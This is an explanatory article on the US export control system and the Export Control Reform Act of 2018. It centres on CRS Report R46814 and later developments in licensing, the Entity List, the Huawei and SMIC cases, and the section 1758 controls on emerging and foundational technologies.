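# The US Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018: Congressional Research Service Report R46814

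## The report and the 2018 law it explains

Export controls require sellers to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, they apply to weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The dual-use controls have had a permanent statutory basis since August 2018, when the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) became law. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service Report R46814, 2021) explains that law and the system around it.

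The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is a nonpartisan staff shared by the committees and members of Congress, and it works only at their direction. Three of its specialists wrote R46814. Ian Fergusson, who coordinated the work, and Christopher Casey cover international trade and finance, and Paul Kerr covers nonproliferation. They wrote for legislators who had passed ECRA three years earlier and now had to oversee it. R46814 begins with a short history, then describes the agencies and their rules, followed by what ECRA added and dropped. It then covers how the Trump administration used the controls, mostly against China, and the Biden administration's first moves. The last chapter lists questions for Congress, such as why Commerce had identified so few emerging technologies, but doesn't answer them.

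Versions 4 and 5 are both dated June 7, 2021, though the file of version 5 is stamped June 10. Some later works date the report to 2024, but no revision from that year seems to exist. A CRS report on advanced semiconductors still referred readers to it in August 2025, although it predates the broad U.S. controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022.

### Who controls what

The Department of Commerce administers most of the system. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports and some military items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the Congressional Research Service, about 97% of U.S. exports by value fell under the EAR in 2019, although very few needed a license. The EAR include the Commerce Control List, which covers specific goods, software and technology. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and a stated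 reason for control.

The State Department licenses exports of munitions, which have their own list and statute, the Arms Export Control Act. Treasury administers the restrictions imposed by economic sanctions. Defense reviews many license applications, Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handle nuclear exports, and Homeland Security and Justice pursue criminal cases.

State's licensing requirements depend on what the article is. Commerce's can also depend on how an item will be used or who is buying it, and these end-use and end-user controls can apply to products that are not on the Commerce Control List. Commerce also promotes exports, which can conflict with controlling them, so in 1985 the Reagan administration moved licensing and enforcement out of the department's trade-promotion arm.

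### From wartime controls to emergency powers

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of that power, the control of exports, to the President. For most of the country's history it did so only in wartime. The modern controls began in 1940, when Congress let the President restrict exports of military equipment, and it added civilian goods in 1942. As Congress wound down the President's emergency economic powers after the war, it kept extending this one, each time with an expiry date. It did so mainly because legislators feared that demand for American goods from a devastated Europe and East Asia would push up prices at home.

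The Export Control Act of 1949 turned existing export controls into a Cold War instrument. The Congressional Research Service traces the modern system to the act's three declared purposes, which were to protect the domestic economy, further U.S. foreign policy, and monitor exports important to national security. The act was due to expire in 1951, but the Korean War intervened, and Congress kept renewing it, largely unchanged, for almost twenty years. Export controls work badly if allies sell the same goods, so in 1949 the United States and its main European allies also set up a Coordinating Committee (COCOM) to align their restrictions on the Soviet bloc. A parallel committee for China followed in 1952.

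By the late 1960s, U.S. export rules were stricter than the ones COCOM had agreed, and U.S. companies complained that European and Japanese rivals were taking their sales. The record of a 1969 House hearing sets out the dispute well. Officials could treat an American product's superiority over its competitors as a reason to refuse a license. The companies replied that this superiority was what won them orders, and that they would lose the market for good if they waited for rivals to catch up.

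Congress sided partly with the companies. The Export Administration Act of 1969 replaced a system that had been close to an embargo. The President could still restrict goods that foreign suppliers also sold, but now had to tell Congress why. The government also had to give exporters its reasons when it refused a license or delayed an application. In 1977 Congress added that the controls on exports to a country would no longer depend only on whether it was Communist. The Export Administration Act of 1979 loosened the system further, and today's EAR derive from that act.

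Export controls had been loosening, but as the Cold War ended, the George H. W. Bush administration expanded end-use and end-user controls to stop the spread of chemical, biological and missile programs. COCOM dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a looser body whose members cannot veto one another's sales.

Meanwhile, the export control statute kept expiring. When the 1969 Act lapsed in 1976, President Gerald Ford kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) the following year, and later presidents used that instead, declaring a national emergency and ordering the existing export rules to continue under it. They did this several times in the 1980s and 1990s, whenever Congress let the 1979 Act expire. After the 1994 lapse, the dual-use controls rested on emergency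 powers for most of the nearly 24 years until ECRA. The only exception was the ten months from November 2000 to August 2001, when Congress revived the 1979 Act.

The system changed substantially in those years even without a new statute. In 2009 the Obama administration began a reform with four goals: one licensing agency, one control list, one enforcement agency and one computer system. It more or less achieved the last of these. The Congressional Research Service's earlier guide, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020), notes that the administration never made a specific proposal for the single licensing agency. The administration did move less sensitive parts and components from State's munitions list to Commerce's list. State's yearly caseload fell by 56% between 2010 and 2018, and BIS's rose by 55%. BIS had therefore already become considerably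 more important by the time Congress wrote a permanent law for it.

### What the 2018 law changed

The President signed ECRA on August 13, 2018, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Export control reform 2.0* (2018). ECRA repealed the 1979 Act and has no expiry date. It kept the existing EAR in force until BIS changes them, and it preserved pending license applications and legal proceedings. ECRA also requires the President to continue using IEEPA for the nonproliferation sanctions that the 1979 Act had contained.

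ECRA requires the President to control exports, reexports (shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (handovers to a new user inside one foreign country), whether the person responsible is American or foreign. It also covers some activities by Americans even when no controlled item moves. The older rules already barred unlicensed help with nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, and ECRA added work for foreign military intelligence services. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, gave the example of an American helping a Chinese military intelligence agency operate a commercial satellite. That could be illegal under the new provision even if the American supplied no controlled equipment, software or technology.

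ECRA is also the first U.S. export control statute to treat economic security explicitly as part of national security. The CRS report covers this in one sentence, which seems too little. The 1949 Act also had an economic purpose, but a defensive one, concerned with shortages and prices. Treating economic security as part of national security gives an administration a stronger basis for controls meant to protect an industrial or technological lead, and much of the later argument over chips is about whether that is a proper use of export controls.

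The 2018 law also gives a statutory basis to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a license. Section 1758 of the law orders the government to identify and control emerging and foundational technologies.

The law also expanded the powers of BIS's investigators. They can inspect books and records, issue subpoenas, carry firearms, execute warrants and make arrests. They can run undercover operations, for which they may buy property, set up companies and deposit money in banks. Commerce can now also take away the export privileges of people convicted of smuggling, espionage, conspiracy or false statements. Before 2018, that power covered violations of export control laws and IEEPA orders.

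ECRA set its own penalties, replacing those that had come from IEEPA. The criminal maximum stayed at $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation. The civil maximum became $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $300,000 figure rises with inflation and is now $374,474, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. This is still the 2025 amount because the White House budget director, Vought (2026), told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* not to adjust their penalties. The government shutdown had prevented the collection of the October 2025 price data used in the adjustment formula.

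CRS describes ECRA's $300,000 maximum civil penalty as an increase from IEEPA's $250,000. Those amounts match the text of the two statutes, but the comparison overstates the change. The IEEPA figure dates from 2007 and has also been rising with inflation. It is now $377,700, slightly above ECRA's. The fixed amount makes little difference in large cases, because the civil maximum on a $10 million sale is $20 million per violation.

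How actively the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the law probably matters more than the maximum penalties the law allows. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in calendar 2025, according to the *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. One case, against the chip-design software company Cadence Design Systems for exports to parties on the Entity List, accounted for $95 million. A House committee voted 44 to 0 on April 22, 2026 to advance a bill that would raise ECRA's maximum civil penalties. Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists no later action.

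### What the law left out

ECRA dropped several parts of the 1979 Act, which CRS reviews one by one. Some had already nearly fallen out of use. The 1979 Act required the Defense Department to keep a list of militarily critical technologies, but congressional auditors found in 2013 that the department had stopped updating it and that nobody was using it for licensing. ECRA also dropped the authority to restrict exports of scarce goods, which had been the original postwar reason for export controls. A few such restrictions remain in the regulations, including limits on exporting unprocessed western red cedar and on shipping horses by sea.

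The 2018 law's omission of crime controls could do more harm. The 1979 Act required a license for exports of crime control and detection equipment. That requirement now exists only in the EAR, so BIS could in principle remove it without asking Congress. The Congressional Research Service thinks this is unlikely.

Congress lost the most oversight over controls imposed for foreign policy reasons. Under the 1979 Act, these controls formed a separate category and had to be renewed every year. To extend one, the administration had to report to Congress on how it would serve U.S. foreign policy or the country's international obligations. The Secretary of Commerce also had to testify about these controls to the responsible committees at least once a year. ECRA still allows controls for foreign policy reasons, but it abolished the separate category and the required renewals, reports and testimony.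 The only specific foreign policy control left in the statute is the license requirement for countries that repeatedly support terrorism.

The 1979 Act required a new decision and explanation every year to keep a foreign-policy control in place, whereas under ECRA such a control stays in place until BIS amends it. ECRA itself also has no expiry date, so it remains in force without Congress having to renew it on a schedule.

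It is harder to say how much supervision Congress lost in practice. Congress repeatedly let the 1979 Act lapse, and the Act was out of force for most of the period after 1994, so Congress was not making much use of the expiry date. ECRA also kept some reporting, requiring Commerce to submit one report a year by December 31. PolicyRisk's summary of the provision, *Annual Report to Congress* (2026), lists nine required subjects, including license processing times, the effect of the controls on American leadership in science and technology, and how closely other countries' controls match. Under the U.S. Code, the report must be unclassified, though Commerce may attach a classified annex. But the report reviews the past year, and no control depends on it.

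After R46814 appeared, Congress required more reporting on export licenses. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), an August 2025 amendment to ECRA requires BIS to report every year on license applications involving companies on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users. These reports must be much more detailed than the general report. Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025) explains that BIS must name the applicant and the recipient, describe the item and its value, and state whether it approved the license. BIS must also report its checks on how these companies use what they receive. The first report was due by August 19, 2026, if Congress had provided the money for it.

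## How an export comes to need a license, and how buyers are listed

Few American exporters ever apply for an export license, but all of them have to know whether they need one. That depends on whether the regulations cover the item, how the control list classifies it, where it is going, what it will be used for, who will receive it, and whether an exception applies.

### The exporter's test

The EAR apply to nearly everything of American origin. The main exclusions are items that another agency controls, such as munitions; books and other informational material; and the results of fundamental research. The EAR also apply to some foreign products. A foreign product on the Commerce Control List is usually covered if more than 25% of it is controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule covers certain items that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment.

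The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. The first two characters of each entry's classification number, the ECCN, give the subject and the type of item. For example, 3A covers electronic equipment and components, and 3E covers related technology. Items that match no entry are labeled EAR99, and most EAR99 goods can go to most countries without a license.

If an item is listed, the exporter next checks its reasons for control, such as national security or missile proliferation, against a chart of countries to see whether the destination requires a license. For example, companies need a license to send jet engine "hot section" technology anywhere except Canada, while many other listed items need one for only a few destinations.

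Even an EAR99 product can require a license, depending on who will use it and for what. A company needs a license to supply a foreign missile program, however ordinary the goods. In April 2020 BIS tightened its rules on military buyers in China, Russia and Venezuela. It expanded "military end use" to include anything that helps to operate, maintain or repair military equipment, so a civilian firm with a maintenance contract from the Chinese military could fall under the rule. That December BIS published a list of 56 Chinese and 45 Russian military end users. It warned that the list was incomplete, so exporters have to check unlisted buyers themselves.

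An exporter whose item requires a license may be able to use a license exception instead, which allows exports without a license under stated conditions. These exceptions can affect exports as much as the control list does. Until 2020, one exception let companies send many listed items to civilian users in China. BIS abolished it because China and other countries of concern were increasingly combining civilian and military technology development. Still, about $22.6 billion of listed items went to China in 2020, and only 2.1% of them by value needed a license, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022).

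Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. An employer or university needs a license if it would need one to send the same technology to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

### How many licenses, and how long they take

According to Congressional Research Service Report R46814, the Export Administration Regulations covered 96.8% of U.S. exports by value in 2019, but only 13.7% of exports were on the Commerce Control List, and 0.4%, or $6.3 billion, required a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods that year. It approved 85.2%, denied 1.1%, and returned 13.3% without a decision, either because they were incomplete or because the exporter didn't need a license.

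A 1.1% denial rate doesn't show how strictly BIS reviews applications. Exporters can often tell in advance which buyers and uses BIS will reject, and few will spend months on a hopeless application, so the rate leaves out sales that companies never tried to make. BIS also attaches conditions to many approvals, such as limits on where or how the buyer may use the item. But lax reviewers would produce a low rate too, so a better test is what BIS approves for the buyers that worry it most.

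The caseload has since grown and then shrunk. BIS processed 37,943 applications in 2023 and about 30,500 in 2025, according to its annual report for fiscal 2025. The report doesn't break down the 2025 figure into approvals and denials. The average processing time rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. BIS attributes part of the 2025 delay to a 43-day government shutdown and notes that 62 days is well under the 90-day limit, but the average doesn't show how many applications exceeded that limit.

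Exporters describe much longer waits. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), some applications had been pending for one to two years, and only 30% of respondents thought BIS followed its own timelines to a great or moderate extent. The council's members want to sell to China and so have a reason to complain, but the semiconductor industry also reported delays on sales to allies. Licenses for chip exports to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

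Understaffing is a serious long-term problem at BIS, but it can't by itself explain why reviews slowed after 2023, when BIS was processing fewer applications. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS's licensing arm had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, although applications grew by 53% between 2013 and 2023. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) points to heavy staff turnover as well as the shutdown. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, was holding up applications by reviewing them personally. Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa had already introduced a bill to speed up reviews, the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, in April.

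The August 2025 law on licensing reports, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, covers only listed companies in countries under a U.S. arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China. It keeps details of individual applications confidential but not aggregate statistics, so the public could eventually learn how often BIS approves sales to these companies.

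### When the agencies disagree

Commerce issues the license, but State, Defense and Energy can review any application. Suppose a company wants to sell a machine tool to a factory in China, and Commerce favors the sale while Defense opposes it. If every stage takes as long as the rules allow, the dispute reaches the President on day 90.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS refers the application to the other agencies | 9 | 9 |
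| The agencies recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| Defense appeals | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department on the losing side appeals | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A board member appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

If Defense misses its 30-day deadline, the rules treat it as having no objection. Commerce has an advantage in the first committee because its secretary picks the chair, who normally decides alone after reading the other departments' recommendations. Assistant secretaries at the next level, and cabinet secretaries at the level after that, decide by majority vote, so the other departments can outvote Commerce. According to the Congressional Research Service, ECRA requires a majority of the relevant agencies to approve licenses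 for hot-section technology, commercial satellites, and emerging and foundational technologies. Some observers had complained that Commerce was overriding Defense.

The President has no deadline. The review clock can also stop, for example while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* that the rules allow such pauses in only a few circumstances. Exporters in its survey still reported average waits far above the official figure, though the sample leaned toward semiconductor companies.

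GAO found that reviewers at other agencies sometimes recommended denying a license just to start a dispute, because BIS would then have to share what it knew about the buyer. BIS kept its background reports on foreign buyers in a separate classified system that few outside reviewers could open. Defense officials also identified seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing this in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Even if they were, BIS had not asked the other departments before changing terms they had agreed to.

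### Foreign rivals and the defense industry

When BIS refuses a license, it has to give its legal grounds and explain what changes would make it reconsider. The exporter can appeal. One possible ground for appeal is foreign availability, which means the exporter has to show that a buyer can get a product of comparable quality from a non-American source, in quantities large enough to make the refusal pointless. BIS may then reverse the denial, but it doesn't have to.

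This does little for a company still waiting for an answer, because it has no denial to appeal. Imran Khalid reports in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) that 82% of the companies with delayed applications in the US-China Business Council's survey said a Chinese or other non-American supplier could take the order. This is the companies' own judgment, and BIS might not agree that the rival products are comparable. But if the companies are right, a long delay can lose them the sale, as a refusal would.

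ECRA added a requirement that BIS assess how each proposed export would affect the American defense industrial base and refuse the license if the harm would be significant. The statute defines three kinds of harm: less availability of products the government is likely to buy for national security, less American production of items developed through government-funded defense research, and the loss of workers with the skills needed for that production. Applicants must disclose whether the export would help establish significant production of such items abroad. The definition sets no minimum size for any of these losses, so BIS has a lot of discretion in deciding which are significant.

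### The Entity List

BIS first published the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about foreign organizations that were diverting goods to weapons of mass destruction programs. Section 1754(a)(2) of ECRA now requires Commerce to keep a list of foreign parties and end uses that threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy. Under the EAR, BIS can list anyone it reasonably believes is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to those interests. It has used this wider standard against companies that helped China build islands in the South China Sea. In October 2019 it listed 20 Chinese security agencies and eight surveillance technology companies over repression in Xinjiang.

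Exporters can still sell to a listed buyer if they get a license. The license requirement usually covers anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary EAR99 goods such as office furniture. Most entries carry a presumption of denial, which means that BIS refuses the license unless there is a strong reason to grant it.

An End-User Review Committee, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, decides who goes on the list. According to BIS listing notices, the committee adds entries by majority vote but can remove or change them only by unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list indefinitely.

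The Entity List had 1,644 entries in fiscal 2020. By September 2025 it covered more than 3,400 entities, according to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions and export control data. BIS added 465 parties in 2023 and 142 in 2025, but as of late July 2026 it had added none since October 9, 2025. Warren's letter to Commerce cites a Reuters report that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. CSIS argues in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that smuggling networks keep switching to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer and fewer of the companies that matter.

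BIS still punishes companies for selling to parties already on the list. In February 2026 it imposed the statutory maximum penalty, $252 million, on the American firm Applied Materials for sending chipmaking equipment to a listed company.

### Huawei and SMIC

BIS listed the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 affiliates in May 2019, on the ground that Huawei had violated U.S. sanctions on Iran. It added 46 more subsidiaries that August. The listing imposed a presumption of denial on everything subject to the EAR, but BIS also issued a temporary general license so companies could keep existing networks running and update existing phones. It extended the license five times before letting it expire in August 2020. By then BIS had also used the foreign direct product rule to restrict the chips Huawei could buy from foreign factories.

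BIS treated SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, more leniently. In September 2020 Commerce warned suppliers that their exports to SMIC carried an unacceptable risk of diversion to military use. SMIC denied any relationship with the Chinese military, and BIS listed it that December. But the presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely capable" of making chips at 10 nanometers or below, where smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing processes. SMIC could still seek American equipment for older processes.

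Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Michael McCaul called this rule "utterly ineffective." The word "uniquely" was a large part of the problem. A tool that can make both 14-nanometer and 7-nanometer chips isn't uniquely capable of making the advanced ones, so it would fall outside the presumption of denial. By contrast, the trade economist Chad Bown had objected to the controls on Huawei and SMIC because he predicted that foreign manufacturers would design American parts out of their products, leaving American companies with less money for research.

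The licensing record suggests that the listings left a lot of room for trade, even with two companies that the government had publicly identified as threats. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licenses for sales to Huawei, worth $61.4 billion, and 188 for sales to SMIC, worth $41.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Exporters almost certainly shipped far less in those six months than the licenses allowed, since all U.S. exports to China in 2020 came to $124.6 billion.

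Approvals for listed companies have since become rare. BIS granted more than 2,100 licenses for them under the Biden administration, mostly for SMIC and Huawei, but only 16 new ones from April through December 2025. The figures are from BIS's fiscal 2025 report, which is openly hostile to the previous administration and compares four years with nine months. Even so, the monthly average fell from about 44 to fewer than two. How much a listing hurts a company depends heavily on how officials choose to handle the license applications.

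### A challenge in court

A listed company has little chance of getting a judge to overrule BIS. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, tried after BIS listed it in July 2020 over alleged forced labor. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but ECRA exempts export control decisions from that law's provisions on judicial review, so Changji Esquel had to argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers. It claimed that ECRA did not allow Commerce to list a company for human rights abuses.

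In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. To win, the company would have had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific limit in the statute, and the judges thought it unlikely to do so. ECRA names protecting human rights among the foreign policy purposes of export controls, which made the company's reading of the statute hard to defend. The court ruled only on a preliminary injunction and did not finally decide the case, but the standard it applied would make almost any listing difficult to overturn.

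### Subsidiaries of listed companies

Until September 2025, a listing covered only the parties it named, so a listed company could buy through an existing or new subsidiary that was not listed. The affiliates rule automatically extended the restrictions to any entity that listed companies own by at least 50%, as BIS explained in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). The stakes of different listed companies are added together, so the rule would cover a joint venture in which two of them each own a quarter. The rule also applies to the military end-user list. If a listed company holds a significant minority stake, the exporter must treat it as a warning sign and investigate further.

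This rule could have extended the Entity List to a very large number of companies without the committee voting on any of them. It would also have forced exporters to trace who owns their customers, which can be difficult where ownership records are poor. BIS suspended the rule for a year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. In November 2026, it extended the suspension through *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule will come back into force on January 10, 2027, unless BIS acts again. For now, an unlisted subsidiary can buy many American products that its listed parent could get only with a license.

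## The order to control emerging and foundational technologies

The Commerce Control List mostly covers technologies whose military uses governments already understand. Congress wrote section 1758 of ECRA to find new technologies before rivals acquire them. According to the Congressional Research Service, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Ed Royce said in April 2018, when the committee took up the bill, that it would close gaps that could let "cutting-edge technology like artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors" reach Beijing. BIS has since adopted 47 controls under section 1758. None covers AI chips, and the only one aimed specifically at AI has lapsed.

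### What section 1758 requires

Section 1758, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the President to lead a permanent process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies. To qualify, a technology must be essential to national security and must not already belong to the older classes of "critical technologies" in foreign investment law. Those classes include munitions, nuclear items, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and anything on the Commerce Control List that the United States controls under a multilateral agreement or to protect regional stability. This leaves mostly EAR99 goods and listed items that BIS controls only lightly, such as those controlled for anti-terrorism reasons.

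The agencies draw on public information, intelligence, evidence from reviews of foreign investments, and outside experts, who are supposed to look five or ten years ahead. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. They must also allow public comment.

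These factors can conflict. Suppose American and Japanese companies make equally good quantum sensors. If the United States alone restricted exports, the American companies would lose sales and China could still buy the Japanese sensors, so a control might do more harm than good even if the sensors were very useful to the military. The statute doesn't specify how the agencies should weigh the factors.

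Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce must control it. Commerce decides how strictly, but it must at least require a license for exports to countries under a U.S. embargo. Arms embargoes count, so this requirement covers China. Commerce can act quickly through interim controls, such as telling a particular company that it now needs a license. It doesn't have to require licenses for some ordinary business activities, such as selling a finished product that a company offers to all its customers or contributing to an industry standard.

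The State Department must also propose each technology to the relevant multilateral group. In practice, this has been the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. If the group hasn't adopted the control within three years, the agency in charge can decide whether national security justifies keeping a U.S.-only control. BIS can therefore impose a control before seeking allied agreement. Every 180 days, Commerce must report on its progress to Congress and to the committee that screens foreign investments.

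### The link to foreign investment

That committee, the interagency Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. Congress expanded its powers in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, passed together with ECRA. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Commerce Launches Rulemaking Process on Foundational Technologies* (2020), supporters of the investment bill had also wanted CFIUS to review certain overseas joint ventures, which they considered effectively acquisitions. Congress left this out and relied on export controls to stop sensitive technology from leaving through such ventures. David Hanke, a former Senate aide who worked on the investment law, recalls in *David Hanke Testimony* (2021) that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported the final version partly because Congress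 had paired it with ECRA.

A technology that BIS controls under section 1758 becomes a "critical technology" for CFIUS. CFIUS can then review some investments that don't give the foreign investor control of the company, and some investors must notify it before completing a deal. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Export Controls on Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine Technologies* (2022) describes how one set of section 1758 controls expanded these mandatory notifications.

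But section 1758 adds less to CFIUS's reach than it seems to, because the definition in the eCFR's *Critical technologies* already covers items on the Commerce Control List that the United States controls under a multilateral agreement or for regional stability. The section 1758 label matters mainly when BIS controls an item on its own, before other governments have agreed to, and for a reason other than regional stability.

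### Fourteen categories, few controls

BIS began by asking the public what counted as an emerging technology. In November 2018, it published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, which listed 14 categories: biotechnology, AI and machine learning, navigation and timing, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, quantum technology, logistics, additive manufacturing (3D printing), robotics, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonics, advanced materials and surveillance. The AI category alone ranged from speech recognition to "AI chipsets." BIS asked for help identifying specific technologies within the categories and did not propose to control everything in them. It also said it would not extend controls to fundamental research.

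Industry groups urged BIS to keep any controls narrow. A license requirement for neural networks in general would have covered a large part of the software industry, including the work of many foreign engineers in American offices. By late 2019, press reports suggested that BIS would restrict particular items instead of whole categories.

BIS didn't ask about foundational technologies until August 2020, two years after ECRA became law. *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) concerned items that BIS controlled lightly or not at all but that might help a foreign military. Its examples were chipmaking equipment and related software, lasers, sensors and underwater systems, which BIS thought could support military innovation in China, Russia or Venezuela.

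By June 2021, when R46814 appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had adopted 37 controls under section 1758, according to the bureau's *Emerging Technology Division* page. It has adopted ten more since. The total of 47 makes the program look bigger than it is, because 24 of the controls cover individual precursor chemicals that BIS added in one rule.

| Date | Agreed in | What BIS controlled | Number |
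|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Wassenaar | Microwave transistors; software to restore computers after an electromagnetic pulse; post-quantum encryption; deep-water acoustic sensors; air-launch platforms for space rockets | 5 |
| January 2020 | No group | Software for training neural networks to analyze geospatial images | 1 |
| June 2020 | Australia Group | Precursor chemicals (24); single-use chambers for growing biological cultures | 25 |
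| October 2020 | Wassenaar | Machine tools that can also 3D-print; software for making advanced chip masks; wafer-finishing technology; tools for extracting data from locked devices; communications-monitoring software for police; suborbital craft | 6 |
| October 2021 | Australia Group | Software for machines that assemble genetic material | 1 |
| August 2022 | Wassenaar | Design software for gate-all-around transistors; gallium oxide and diamond substrates; pressure gain combustion | 4 |
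| January 2023 | Australia Group | Marine toxins | 4 |
| December 2024 | Australia Group | Automated peptide synthesizers | 1 |

R46814 lists the cultivation chambers and precursor chemicals with the geospatial software as technologies that BIS itself had identified, separate from the Wassenaar items. This is a little misleading, because the controls on the chambers and chemicals came from Australia Group decisions, and only the geospatial software control was a purely American initiative.

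That control covered software specially designed to train a type of neural network to analyze geospatial images automatically. The United States proposed it to Wassenaar but couldn't get a consensus. BIS extended the temporary control twice and let it expire in January 2023, although section 1758 allows unilateral controls to continue when national security warrants them.

### What changed in 2022

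In May 2022 BIS stopped distinguishing emerging technologies from foundational ones and began calling them all section 1758 technologies. ECRA defines neither term and doesn't require BIS to treat them differently. BIS explained the problem in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal to control four marine toxins. The toxins could count as foundational because they occur in nature, but the new methods that made them easier to produce could count as emerging. The same technology might also be in production at one company and still in development at its competitors. BIS acknowledged that sorting technologies in this way had sometimes delayed controls.

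BIS had proposed the toxin controls as unilateral, but they had become multilateral by the time it adopted them in *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023).

The control on automated peptide synthesizers took longer. These machines have many legitimate uses, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) was concerned that advances in them were making it easier to produce controlled toxins. BIS requested comments in September 2022 and received five, according to the National Law Review. One commenter argued that the machines were not a practical way to make toxins, with one minor exception. BIS adopted the control in December 2024, more than two years after requesting comments.

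In August 2022, *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) introduced the section 1758 controls that matter most for advanced chips. One of them covers software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current on and off, and in this design it surrounds the channel the current flows through. This gives the gate more control over the current, which is key to making chips at 3 nanometers and below.

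The new BIS control excludes most chip-design software. It applies only to software that is specially designed for gate-all-around chips and that either turns a description of a circuit into a layout ready for manufacturing or optimizes the chip's power use or timing. Even this limited control was hard to apply, because companies generally don't build separate design software for each type of transistor. BIS acknowledged the difficulty, asked the industry which features were particularly suited to gate-all-around designs, and delayed the control for 60 days.

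The same rule covered gallium oxide and diamond substrates, which manufacturers could use for electronics that withstand higher voltages and temperatures. It also covered pressure gain combustion, which could improve the efficiency of gas turbine engines by more than 10%. BIS hadn't found any engine in production that used the technique, so this control came close to Congress's aim of catching technologies before they matured. But all four controls came from a December 2021 agreement among Wassenaar's members. Although BIS published these four before the meeting's other decisions, it took eight months to do so.

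### Controls outside the process

BIS used powers other than section 1758 for its most ambitious technology controls. It issued the October 2022 AI chip rule under ECRA's general authority, which let it act without asking for comments first. In September 2024 it added controls on quantum computers and their components, advanced chipmaking tools, gate-all-around technology and additive manufacturing (Morgan Lewis, *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership*, 2024). BIS doesn't count any of the September 2024 controls as section 1758 controls, even though quantum computing and additive manufacturing were on its 2018 list and chipmaking equipment was one of its examples in 2020.

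The September 2024 rule requires licenses for exports worldwide, but Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) explains that partner countries with comparable controls are eligible for a license exception. The exception gives other governments a reason to adopt similar rules without waiting for Wassenaar. Since Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, a smaller group of allies can agree on controls that probably wouldn't get through Wassenaar.

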